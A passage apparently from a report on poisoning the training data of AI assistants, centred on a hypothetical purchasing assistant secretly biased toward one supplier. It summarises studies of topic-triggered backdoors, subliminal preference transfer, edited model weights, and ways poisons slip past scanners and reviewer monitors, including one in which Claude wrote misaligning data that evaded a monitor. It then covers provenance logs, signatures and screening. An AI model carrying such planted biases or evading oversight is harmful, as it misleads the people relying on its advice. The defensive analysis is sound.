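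The choice of trigger also mattered. Mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8b rose by more than 80 points with phrases unrelated to the conversation, but by only 5.6 points with "What do you think?" and 6.7 with "please". One likely reason is that "please" also appears in many clean requests, whose answers don't mention Tesla. The most effective triggers in this test were also among the oddest-looking, which should make them somewhat easier to notice when reading training data.

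### When the topic is the trigger

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, replaced the trigger phrase with a subject. The attacker chooses a trigger scenario, such as any discussion of Joe Biden, and a virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The poisoned model is meant to answer requests in that scenario as if the user had added the virtual prompt. The poisoned training pairs are ordinary questions about Biden with answers that follow the virtual prompt, but they don't include the prompt itself.

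The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 pairs, of which 520 were poisoned. The share of its answers about Biden that were negative rose from 0 to 44.5 per cent. In separate attacks, the negative share rose from 6 to 72 per cent for OpenAI and from 10 to 32 per cent for abortion. With only 26 poisoned pairs, 26 per cent of answers about Biden were negative.

Answers about neighbouring subjects barely changed. The share of negative answers rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent for Kamala Harris and from 35.5 to 36 per cent for Donald Trump. The largest change among 27 comparison topics was for DeepMind, from 6.2 to 11.5 per cent after the attack on OpenAI. An auditor who tested the model only on nearby politicians or companies would have found almost no sign of the attack.

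The same method can promote a company. When the poisoned answers praised OpenAI, the share of positive answers rose from 82 to 97 per cent. Of these tests, this one is the closest to a commercial bias. The bias would be hard to notice because the clean model's answers about OpenAI were already mostly positive. GPT-4, which scored the answers out of ten, deducted one point for the added praise and two for the slant against Biden.

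Yan and colleagues call their method a backdoor, but acknowledge in a footnote that "targeted poisoning" is the stricter term. Users can't ask their question without mentioning the topic that triggers the attack, because the topic is part of what they want to know. For an auditor, that makes the attack more like a bias than a secret phrase. Similarly, if a packaging buyer's assistant leans towards A, every question that would reveal the problem is a normal question about packaging.

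### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a large clean dataset doesn't stop a few poisoned documents from planting a backdoor. They pre-trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and tried to plant a trigger that would make the models produce gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

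Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the reverse for a preference without a trigger. They told a teacher model to love Catholicism and to write short answers to general requests, then removed answers that referred to Catholicism. A student model trained on the remaining answers still tended to name Catholicism when asked for its favourite religion. With the poisoned share held at 40 per cent, a dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

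A recommendation bias may differ from a trigger-based backdoor because training pulls the probability of recommending A towards A's share of the examples that the model cannot tell apart. If a trigger appears only in ten poisoned pairs, A is the answer in every pair with the trigger, however many clean pairs the dataset holds. The attacker then needs only enough poisoned pairs for the model to learn the connection between the trigger and A. Without a trigger, every honest recommendation in the dataset dilutes the poisoned pairs. If the purchasing assistant's owner added 240 honest recommendations, split evenly, A's share would fall from 29 per cent to 27.

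Yan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their 52,000 clean pairs did little to protect the model, since only seven mentioned Biden. When the researchers added roughly 520 clean pairs about Biden to a dataset with 260 poisoned ones, negative answers fell from 44.5 to 13 per cent.

Adding similar clean data can even strengthen a trigger-based backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists made for other users, the student answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

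Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to tie the German to the task, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the best explanation for it. When the researchers removed the name from the poisoned examples, the effect disappeared. So extra honest recommendations should weaken a general bias towards A, but they might strengthen a backdoor that depends on a phrase. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained a similar contrast, because for every harmful request with the trigger there was one without it that the model learned to refuse.

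The evidence that the share of poisoned data matters more for a preference than for a backdoor is weak. Draganov and colleagues' comparison used one student model, one subject and two dataset sizes, one twice the other. They measured the preference with 50 versions of a question, so a rate near 50 per cent has a sampling error of about 7 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate difference. Besides lacking a trigger, their attack differs from a backdoor by spreading a faint signal over thousands of examples. Souly and colleagues say they tested only a narrow set of backdoors.

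Fu and colleagues varied the percentage of poisoned data in their brand experiments and found that brand mentions rose exponentially with it. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, their fitted curve implies that each extra half a percentage point roughly doubled the mention rate. But the number of poisoned examples rose along with the percentage, so the experiments can't separate their effects. No published experiment appears to have varied the two independently for a choice between products. Until one does, a small percentage of poisoned data is a poor reason to feel reassured, especially if few of the clean examples concern the same kind of request.

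### Why a trigger scanner would miss a bias

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for triggers and doesn't require knowledge of what the backdoor does. It first feeds the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to respond by reproducing their poisoned examples, often including the trigger. The scanner picks out strings that recur in these outputs and adds each one to a set of ordinary prompts. A true trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the output without it. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others, so that the rest of the prompt has little connection to the trigger. The scanner doesn't need the exact string, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

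All these signals depend on comparing a prompt with the trigger to the same prompt without it. If the bias has no trigger, no string will switch it on, and the scanner will correctly report that it found none. The bias would also make the model's choice of supplier only slightly more predictable. If a clean assistant picks A in 27 per cent of cases and the other three suppliers equally often, the entropy of its choice, a measure of unpredictability, is 2.00 bits. At 40 per cent it would be 1.92 bits. A backdoor that always produced A would reduce it to zero.

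A biased model might still reproduce some of its poisoned pairs in the scanner's first stage, though Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this only on models with backdoors. Those pairs would be of limited help because they look like clean ones. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model that a customer reaches only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

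Other methods look for triggers that have a meaning, which might help with a bias confined to packaging. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to work out which circumstances set off a known planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can find phrases similar to a trigger. For a model whose trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT", it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. A hint that vague could still lead an auditor to look at packaging. If the assistant favours A for everything, these methods have no special circumstance to find.

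A clean scan is therefore evidence about backdoors only. Counting recommendations can reveal a bias, but it will miss a backdoor if none of the test requests contains the trigger. Draganov and colleagues found a similar difference when they questioned their poisoned models directly. A judge model flagged something odd in every evaluation of the always-on version, compared with 30 per cent for a clean model, but the method did much worse on a version with a trigger.

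A bias has one advantage for the company, because evidence of it builds up in the company's own records. A few thousand logged recommendations, sorted by type of goods, could show that the model recommended A unusually often for packaging, whereas the same logs would contain no trace of a backdoor that nobody had used yet. But the logs can't show what a clean model would have recommended, and a company that bought the finished model may have no clean version to compare it with.

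## Recording where training data came from

If the purchasing assistant seems from its logs to favour supplier A, its owner will want to know which training examples caused the bias and who wrote them. A model's weights contain no list of sources, so the owner can find out only if someone recorded this before training. A provenance record is a checkable record of who made a piece of training data, when and how they made it, and what anyone has done to it since. What it needs to cover depends on who could have poisoned the data.

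| Route | Who can write to it | Who might profit from a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors and data vendors | Writers, their editors, and anyone with access to the vendor's files | A supplier competing for one customer's orders |
| Public datasets | Anyone whose contributions the maintainers accept, or who takes over a maintainer's account | A company whose market many of the dataset's users serve |
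| User feedback | Any user who can rate answers | A seller, or an employee who takes commission from one |
| A teacher model's outputs | The teacher's developer, and anyone who poisoned the teacher's own data | The teacher's developer, or a brand that paid for the poison |
| Base models and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) | The developer, the authors of the web text it trained on, and anyone who can overwrite the stored weights | A large consumer brand, since one model serves many companies |

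### Contractors and public datasets

A contractor's writers choose both the request and the answer in every pair they supply. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared attackers who have that control with attackers who can only rate a chatbot's answers. The researchers planted false facts about two invented things, Wag and Drizzle, in the preference-tuning data of Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot model. Each training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. Before training, the model preferred the planted fact in about 5 per cent of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 97 per cent when the attacker wrote the answers, and in 51 or 65 per cent, depending on the design, when the attacker could only rate them.

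The motive is also strongest here. Suppose the company spends 10 million dollars a year with the four suppliers and always follows the assistant's advice. A rise in A's share from 27 to 40 per cent would be worth 1.3 million dollars a year to A, far more than a contractor would normally charge for 250 training pairs.

Many public datasets accept examples from volunteers. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, the software company ServiceNow's account of its experiments on AI agents, describes how an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. *Trained to betray*, by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses poisoned datasets and checkpoints that lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Both concern harmful actions, which a dataset's maintainers could probably spot more easily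 than a biased recommendation.

An attacker may also be able to hijack an official source. On November 17, 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on the main public index of Python software. The toolkit kept working while hidden code stole credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). The attacker uploaded the second version after the index had quarantined the first. The attack targeted software rather than training data, but the stolen credentials included those for Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public datasets and models, so a thief could use them to alter data as well.

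### User feedback

Some chatbot providers train on the ratings that users give. Users can't write the model's answers, but Hilel and colleagues found that this restriction offers limited protection. Their attacker asked the model to choose between a true statement and a false one, then gave a thumbs-up whenever it produced the false one. After training on these ratings, the model also favoured the false statement when answering ordinary questions.

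They tried the same thing with invented financial headlines, such as a report that Apple had cancelled a new iPhone. With 2,000 ordinary ratings in the training data, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from about 27 to 85 per cent. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the preference rose from 32 to 73 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60 per cent.

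These experiments probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The ordinary ratings were unrelated to the headlines and came from a dataset that Zephyr-7B had already trained on, so they did little to counteract the poisoned ones. A large provider presumably collects far more ratings and discards some suspicious ones. Still, companies do train commercial models on user feedback. Hilel and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that such training had unexpectedly made a model too flattering.

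The purchasing assistant's raters would be the company's own buyers. A buyer who takes commission from A could give a thumbs-up to every recommendation of A without making any special requests, and the ratings would look sincere. A company that trains on feedback therefore needs to record which account gave each rating.

### Teacher models

As the Gibble experiments showed, a student can inherit its teacher's bias. A teacher's developer has an obvious motive to introduce such a bias if it also sells other products. Developers of AI agents also often let a teacher browse live websites and then train a student on the record of what the teacher did. Whoever controls one of those websites can influence the student's training data without editing any dataset directly.

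### Web text and base models

Strangers can add text to other people's web pages, and some of it may end up in a base model's pre-training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training dataset. They multiplied three proportions:

- 3.4 per cent of 181,857 crawled pages had a comment section.
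- Software for extracting a page's text kept 71.9 per cent of the comments planted there.
- 5.5 per cent of the pages with surviving comments then passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The resulting rate is 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, that many documents were enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 pages. Paying for ordinary web advertisements wouldn't work, because the extracted text doesn't include them.

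Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so their estimate may not fully account for spam protection. The estimate also relies on one publicly documented set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The researchers suggest that developers flag text from pages where anyone can post, and compare saved versions of a page to see what strangers have added.

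They also tested whether such text changes which brand a model favours. They pre-trained models on text that included comparisons favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to pairs of sentences that differed only in which brand they favoured. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters assigned the higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's brand in 52.5 per cent of cases. When the planted comparisons made up 0.01 per cent of the training tokens, the rate was 71.2 per cent.

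Fine-tuning on clean instruction data removed most of this effect. The poisoned model's rate fell to 54.6 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model after the same fine-tuning. With only 20 test items for each pair of brands, a gap that small could be chance. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect at the highest dose. Larger models kept less, which is mildly reassuring for companies that build on them, though even the largest model tested was tiny by commercial standards.

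A backdoor with a trigger may last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) pre-trained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch with 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent. When the trigger appeared, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92 per cent of the time. In this study, larger models were more vulnerable. The backdoor may have been helped to survive because the clean data didn't contain the trigger. This can't be the full explanation, since Graf and colleagues' clean data presumably contained little about aircraft makers either.

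### Altered checkpoints

An attacker who can reach a model's stored weights doesn't need training data to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a method named Lazarus, in which researchers planted one by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. They chose neurons that rarely activate, so the model behaved normally until the trigger appeared, which could be as ordinary as a change of date.

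An attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A model that a company built itself is therefore also at risk. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the backdoor technique in a real attack. If a model comes from elsewhere, someone could also have altered it before publication, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned models on public hubs as one way to distribute hidden behaviour.

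Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas the Lazarus edits make large changes to a few. AI agents also spotted the edits when researchers asked them to look. However, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* points out that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs.

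The comparison would be less useful for finding a recommendation bias caused by poisoned data. The model learns such a bias through ordinary fine-tuning, so the changes to its weights would probably look ordinary too. The owner would need to examine the data instead.

### A record for the contractor's batch

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on keeping records. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to log where data came from and what happens to it, and to keep that log in a signed database that people can add to but not rewrite.

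Here is what an entry for the contractor's 250 pairs might look like. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 17 |
| Batch | Purchasing assistant, contractor's pairs, version 1 |
| Supplier of the data | Contractor K, contract 2026-114 |
| Writers | W-04 (90 pairs), W-07 (85), W-11 (75); the contractor holds their names |
| Written | March 2–13, 2026 |
| Received | March 16, 2026, by the data manager |
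| Contents | 60 supplier recommendations, 190 pairs for other tasks |
| Method | Written by hand, except that a language model drafted 40 summaries; name and version attached |
| Basis for the recommendations | The company's supplier ratings of February 1, 2026 |
| Interests declared | No writer or editor has ties to suppliers A, B, C or D |
| Parent records | None; original work |
| Hash of the whole file | 5e1c…b03d |
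| Hashes of single pairs | List of 250 attached, with the writer's code beside each |
| Contractor's signature | Attached; checked March 16 |
| Previous log code | 8a40…77f2 |

The writers' codes may be the most useful part. Suppose each writer supplied 20 of the 60 recommendations, each set of 20 was originally divided equally among the four suppliers, and all ten altered pairs are W-07's. A's share is then 29 per cent in the full dataset, 42 per cent in the contractor's batch and 75 per cent among W-07's recommendations. Without the codes, nobody could calculate the 75 per cent figure, and 42 per cent might be the most suspicious share the company could find.

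Recording the basis for the recommendations is useful too. If the contractor had to follow ratings from a certain date, a reviewer can check the stated reasons against those ratings.

### Hashes, signatures and the log

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as a given file.

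If someone at the company edits ten pairs after delivery, the file's hash will no longer match the one in the record. The hashes of individual pairs will then show which ten changed. Harmless changes, such as a different character encoding or an extra space at the end of a line, also alter a hash, so the company and the contractor should agree on an exact file format first.

A hash alone doesn't show who made a file, because anyone can compute one. The contractor signs the batch using the file's hash and a private key, a secret number that only the contractor should have. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check the signature but not to create a new one. The company should get the public key separately, for instance when it signs the contract, because an intruder who can replace a file in transit could also replace a key sent with it.

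The NSA guidance recommends that whoever makes each later revision sign it too. This would help if the contractor's editor had altered W-07's pairs. The contractor's records would contain W-07's signed original and the editor's signed revision, and comparing them would reveal the ten changes. A company that receives only the final file, with one signature for the whole batch, cannot tell the writer's work from the editor's.

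To make the log hard to rewrite, the company can compute a new code each time it adds a record:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, H is the hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous code, and ‖ means joining the two. If someone later changes record 17, the codes for that record and every record after it will no longer match. A person who controlled the entire log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest code to someone outside, such as its auditor.

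### Keeping track of altered and generated examples

Staff change most datasets before training. They correct mistakes, merge files and delete duplicates, and they may use a language model to produce more examples. Each step can separate an example from its source. The NSA guidance suggests storing any permanently altered item as a new entry with the change documented. If each new entry also lists the examples it came from, the company can trace an example back through any number of steps.

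Cleaning is simple to record. When a script standardises product codes, it produces a new version of each pair it changes. The log links the old version's hash to the new one's, and records the script's version and the name of the person who ran it.

Merging needs more care because if the public dataset and the contractor's batch contain the same pair, a program that removes duplicates will keep only one copy. That copy should list both sources. Otherwise, a poisoned pair from the contractor could be labeled as coming only from the public dataset and stay in use after the company discards the contractor's batch.

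A hash can't connect a paraphrased text to the original, but the bias can survive paraphrasing. When Graf and colleagues used a rewriting step on planted text, about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning, while less natural-looking poison lost its effect. Suppose the purchasing company has software rewrite each of its 1,000 pairs once, giving it 2,000. If the suppliers' names survive, the ten altered pairs become 20. The ten new ones would look like the company's own work unless their records listed the contractor's pairs as parents.

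Generated examples are often based on several existing ones. If a language model writes 50 new recommendations after seeing five existing ones, the record should include all five, along with the model's exact version, the instructions it received and the sampling settings. If the company can access the model only through an online service, it can't hash the weights. It can record the version name and the date, but it has to trust that the provider hasn't changed the model without changing its name.

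A list of a generated example's parents includes every example that could have influenced it, even those that didn't. After several rounds of generation from mixed examples, most of a dataset may descend from every source the company has ever used, and investigators will no longer be able to use the record to narrow down where a bias came from. Generating new examples from one source at a time avoids this but makes them somewhat less varied.

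### Bills of materials and signed models

A customer who buys the assistant won't usually see the company's log, but may receive a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. OWASP recommends using its own format, CycloneDX, to track the origins and transformations of data, and using version control to detect changes to a dataset. CycloneDX was originally for software, but has covered machine-learning models and datasets since 2023. An entry for a dataset can list its owner and the people responsible for it, and an entry for a model can link to the datasets it was trained on.

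SPDX, a similar format from the Linux Foundation, added separate sections for AI models and datasets in 2024. The dataset section has fields for how people collected and prepared the data and for any known bias. The bias field depends on someone knowing about a bias and being willing to report it.

Either format can describe the contractor's batch as one component. The customer would then learn that Contractor K supplied 250 pairs, but not that W-07 wrote 85 of them. The company could also include a hash of its detailed record in the bill. It could then keep the record confidential, and later show it to an auditor and prove that it hadn't changed the record since issuing the bill.

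Model signing applies the same method to weights. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool hashes each file in a model and signs a list of the hashes, so a customer can check that a downloaded model is the one its publisher signed. This would catch a Lazarus edit made on the download server, but not one made before signing or a bias that the model learned in training.

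The NSA guidance also tells buyers to consider requiring anyone who supplies a dataset or model to certify formally that it is free of known compromised data. A supplier that has never checked its data could truthfully sign such a certificate, because it covers only compromised data the supplier knows about. A buyer would learn more by asking what checks the supplier carried out, and on which version of the data.

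### Whom the guidance and the law bind

The NSA guidance is voluntary. Defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged to review" it, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). A company can still make parts of it binding on a supplier by putting them in a contract. For example, the contract could let the company refuse to pay for any batch that arrives without signatures and writers' codes.

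The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training data properly, which includes keeping track of its origin and of steps such as labelling and cleaning. The technical documentation must describe the data's provenance where relevant. Article 15 requires protection against cyberattacks, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components.

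These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days earlier, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training content and keep technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
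| Data governance and protection against poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit and education | December 2, 2027 |
| The same | Providers of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | August 2, 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the new duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. Separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use.

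An assistant that chooses packaging suppliers doesn't appear to be in any of the listed high-risk areas, so Articles 10 and 15 would not apply to it. They would apply to a similar assistant that recommends which job applicants to interview. But Article 10's rules on bias focus on health, safety, fundamental rights and unlawful discrimination. If a private college planted a preference for applicants who trained there, that bias might not fall under those rules. Article 15's duty to guard against data poisoning fits that case better because it concerns the manipulation itself.

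The rules for general-purpose models mostly affect the developer of the base model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model counts as its provider only if the change is large, with an indicative threshold of a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs uses far less. The base model's developer must publish a summary of its training content, but the summary is far too broad to reveal a paid-for preference.

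Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems whose manipulative or deceptive techniques distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Paying slightly too much for cardboard is probably not significant enough to count. For most companies that fine-tune an assistant to recommend products, contracts will therefore matter more than the Act in determining which records they can demand.

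### A valid signature on bad data

A signature is evidence that someone holding a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but that person may not be the key's rightful holder. In June 2026, attackers used hijacked publishing credentials to release malicious software packages under a name belonging to Red Hat, according to the security company NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The packages carried integrity signatures under SLSA, a widely used scheme for recording how software was built, so somebody who checked only that the signatures were valid would have installed them.

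The rightful holder may also be dishonest or mistaken. The NSA guidance makes this point about content credentials, a kind of signed label for images and other media. They help a reader judge where something came from but can't establish that it is true. The same applies to most entries in the sample record. The company can verify the hashes and the date of receipt itself, but it has only the contractor's word that people wrote most of the pairs by hand and that nobody involved had ties to a supplier.

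Asking for that declaration is still worthwhile. A writer who might accept money from A has to consider that the company can use the record to trace any suspicious pairs to a code, and the code to a name. If the company later proves that A paid an editor, the signed declaration will help it recover its costs from the contractor. But if the editor changed the ten pairs before the contractor signed the batch, and kept no earlier versions, every hash will match and the signature will be valid, so the company can find the altered pairs only by examining what they recommend.

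## Screening examples before training

Screening means checking examples before a model trains on them and holding back the suspicious ones. Some checks cost much more than others. A script can count names in a million examples almost for free, a language model costs a little for each example it reads, and a person might need a minute for each. A sensible company runs the cheap checks on everything and has staff review only the examples those checks flag.

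### Counting names by source

The purchasing assistant's dataset holds 240 recommendations of four equally good suppliers, so supplier A should have about 60 of them. It has 70. Counts in unpoisoned datasets also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of recommendations and p is the expected share. With n = 240 and p = 0.25, the standard deviation is 6.7. A's count is therefore about one and a half standard deviations above expectation. Chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about 8 per cent of the time, so the count would not raise suspicion.

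The ten altered pairs become much more conspicuous when the company counts each source separately.

| Group | Recommendations | Expected for A | Actual for A | Standard deviations above | Chance of this by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 240 | 60 | 70 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Contractor's batch | 60 | 15 | 25 | 3.0 | 0.3% |
| Writer W-07 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 5.2 | 1 in 260,000 |

The company can fill in the last two rows only if it has a provenance record. It can also count recommendations by type of goods. If all ten altered pairs were about packaging, A would have 20 of the 40 packaging recommendations, which is 3.7 standard deviations more than expected, even if the company pooled every source.

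A company that counts many groups will get some false alarms. Three sources and four suppliers make 12 counts, so even if every source is honest, the chance that at least one count looks as bad as the contractor's is about 4 per cent. With 20 sources and 50 suppliers there are 1,000 counts, and a few will usually look that bad by chance. An excess is a reason to read the pairs before accusing anyone.

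The expected share is the hardest number to estimate. Real suppliers are seldom equally good, so the company would need to use its own ratings to work out how often each one should be recommended. If it can't, it can compare the sources with each other. A receives 45 of the 180 recommendations in the other two sources, which is also 25 per cent, but that figure is itself subject to chance, and allowing for this reduces the contractor's excess to about 2.5 standard deviations.

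### Text-quality filters and bias classifiers

Counting names works when the company knows which ones to count. More general filters screen for badly written or prejudiced text. Chaudhari and colleagues tried several of these filters on the poisoned review summaries from their Gibble experiments.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Garbled text has high perplexity, so a filter can remove it by discarding high scores. The Gibble answers averaged 7.8 and the clean answers 14.1, so such a filter would have discarded clean answers first.

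The perplexity gap between the advertisements and the clean answers is probably larger than a company would normally see. Gemma2-27B both wrote the advertisements and calculated the perplexities, and a model tends to assign low perplexity to its own text. The clean answers came from older public datasets. Still, there is little reason to expect a perplexity filter to catch fluent text, whether a person or a model wrote it. An unusually low score might be more useful as a sign that a contractor used a language model to write training pairs that the contractor claims people wrote.

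The bias classifiers did no better. A toxicity classifier flagged no answers, poisoned or clean. HONEST, a measure of hurtful language, gave 0.008 for the poisoned answers and 0.006 for the clean ones. Regard, which measures how a text portrays groups of people, rated 61.4 per cent of the clean answers negative and 3.1 per cent positive, compared with 32.9 and 19.0 per cent of the poisoned answers, presumably because a cheerful advertisement makes the summary of a complaint sound less negative.

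Chaudhari and colleagues take the Regard result as evidence of stealth, because the poisoned answers look more neutral than the clean ones. It is also the largest difference between poisoned and clean answers on any of the classifiers. But the researchers measured it by comparing poisoned and clean answers to the same requests, and a company that receives a contractor's batch has only one answer to each request.

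### A language model as reviewer

Chaudhari and colleagues also had Qwen2-32B score each pair for bias, from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme). They didn't tell it which bias to look for, since a real defender wouldn't know. The scores for the Gibble examples had the same distribution as those for clean answers from five other tasks, so no cut-off would have separated the two groups.

The researchers made the test harder for the reviewer by revising the advertisements over ten rounds to lower their bias scores from Qwen2-14B, a smaller model from the same family. The average score fell to 1.6. But advertisements written in a single attempt averaged only 2.8, and the scoring instructions described anything from 1 to 3 as minimal bias.

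The wording of those instructions may have mattered more than the revisions. In one printed example, the smaller model wrote that the answer could steer the reader towards Gibble Photos, and gave it a score of 2 out of 10. The instructions listed political, cultural, racial, gender, religious and cognitive bias as examples, and promoting a photo storage service doesn't clearly fit any of them.

### Written rules for each task

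Chaudhari and colleagues recommend writing down what an answer to each kind of request must not contain. For instance, a summary of a product review must not suggest other products, and code may import libraries only from an approved list. A language model would check every request and answer against the rules for its task and pass violations to a person, so nobody would have to guess what the attacker wants. The researchers didn't test this idea, but it would probably work well on the Gibble examples, because those examples suggest another product.

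The purchasing assistant could use such rules for most of its tasks.

| Task | Rule | Can a single pair break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain delivery terms | Name no supplier | Yes |
| Summarise a quotation | Name only the supplier that sent it | Yes |
| Recommend a supplier when one has the best rating | Name that supplier | Yes |
| Recommend a supplier when several are tied | Over the whole batch, name each about equally often | No |

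The last row covers all ten altered pairs. A rule against naming suppliers would make the task impossible, and a pair that recommends A for packaging tape is correct if A is as good as the others. Favoritism toward A shows up only across the whole batch, so the company again has to count recommendations.

The company could take the choice of supplier away from the contractor by picking at random among the tied suppliers for each request and asking the contractor to write only the explanation. A script could then flag any example that names a different supplier. This works only for data that the company commissions, not for existing public datasets.

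### Poison that a reviewer does find

Reviewer models are much better at catching answers that are plainly wrong. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one particular politician. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones in three proportions and drew 100 at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

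| Poisoned share of the mixture | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The reviewer raised two false alarms in each sample of 100. A sample from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the reviewer seems to have given its top rating to fewer than half of them. If the same rates held for 1,000 pairs of which ten were poisoned, the company would have to read about 24 pairs, four of them poisoned. Reading them would take half an hour, and Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation.

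These numbers are very small, and most kinds of poisoned data are less obvious than encouragement to commit political violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler data may get past a reviewer. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor like those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough practice against the monitor, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

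### Preferences hidden in unrelated answers

The hardest data to screen expresses a preference without mentioning its object. Draganov and colleagues used short answers of this kind to make a student model favour Catholicism. Their other targets were Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The teacher model answered 52,000 everyday requests from a public dataset, such as finding the capital of Spain, and the researchers deleted every answer that a word list or a reviewer model flagged for any trace of the target. The remaining answers looked like ordinary data for training a model to be concise.

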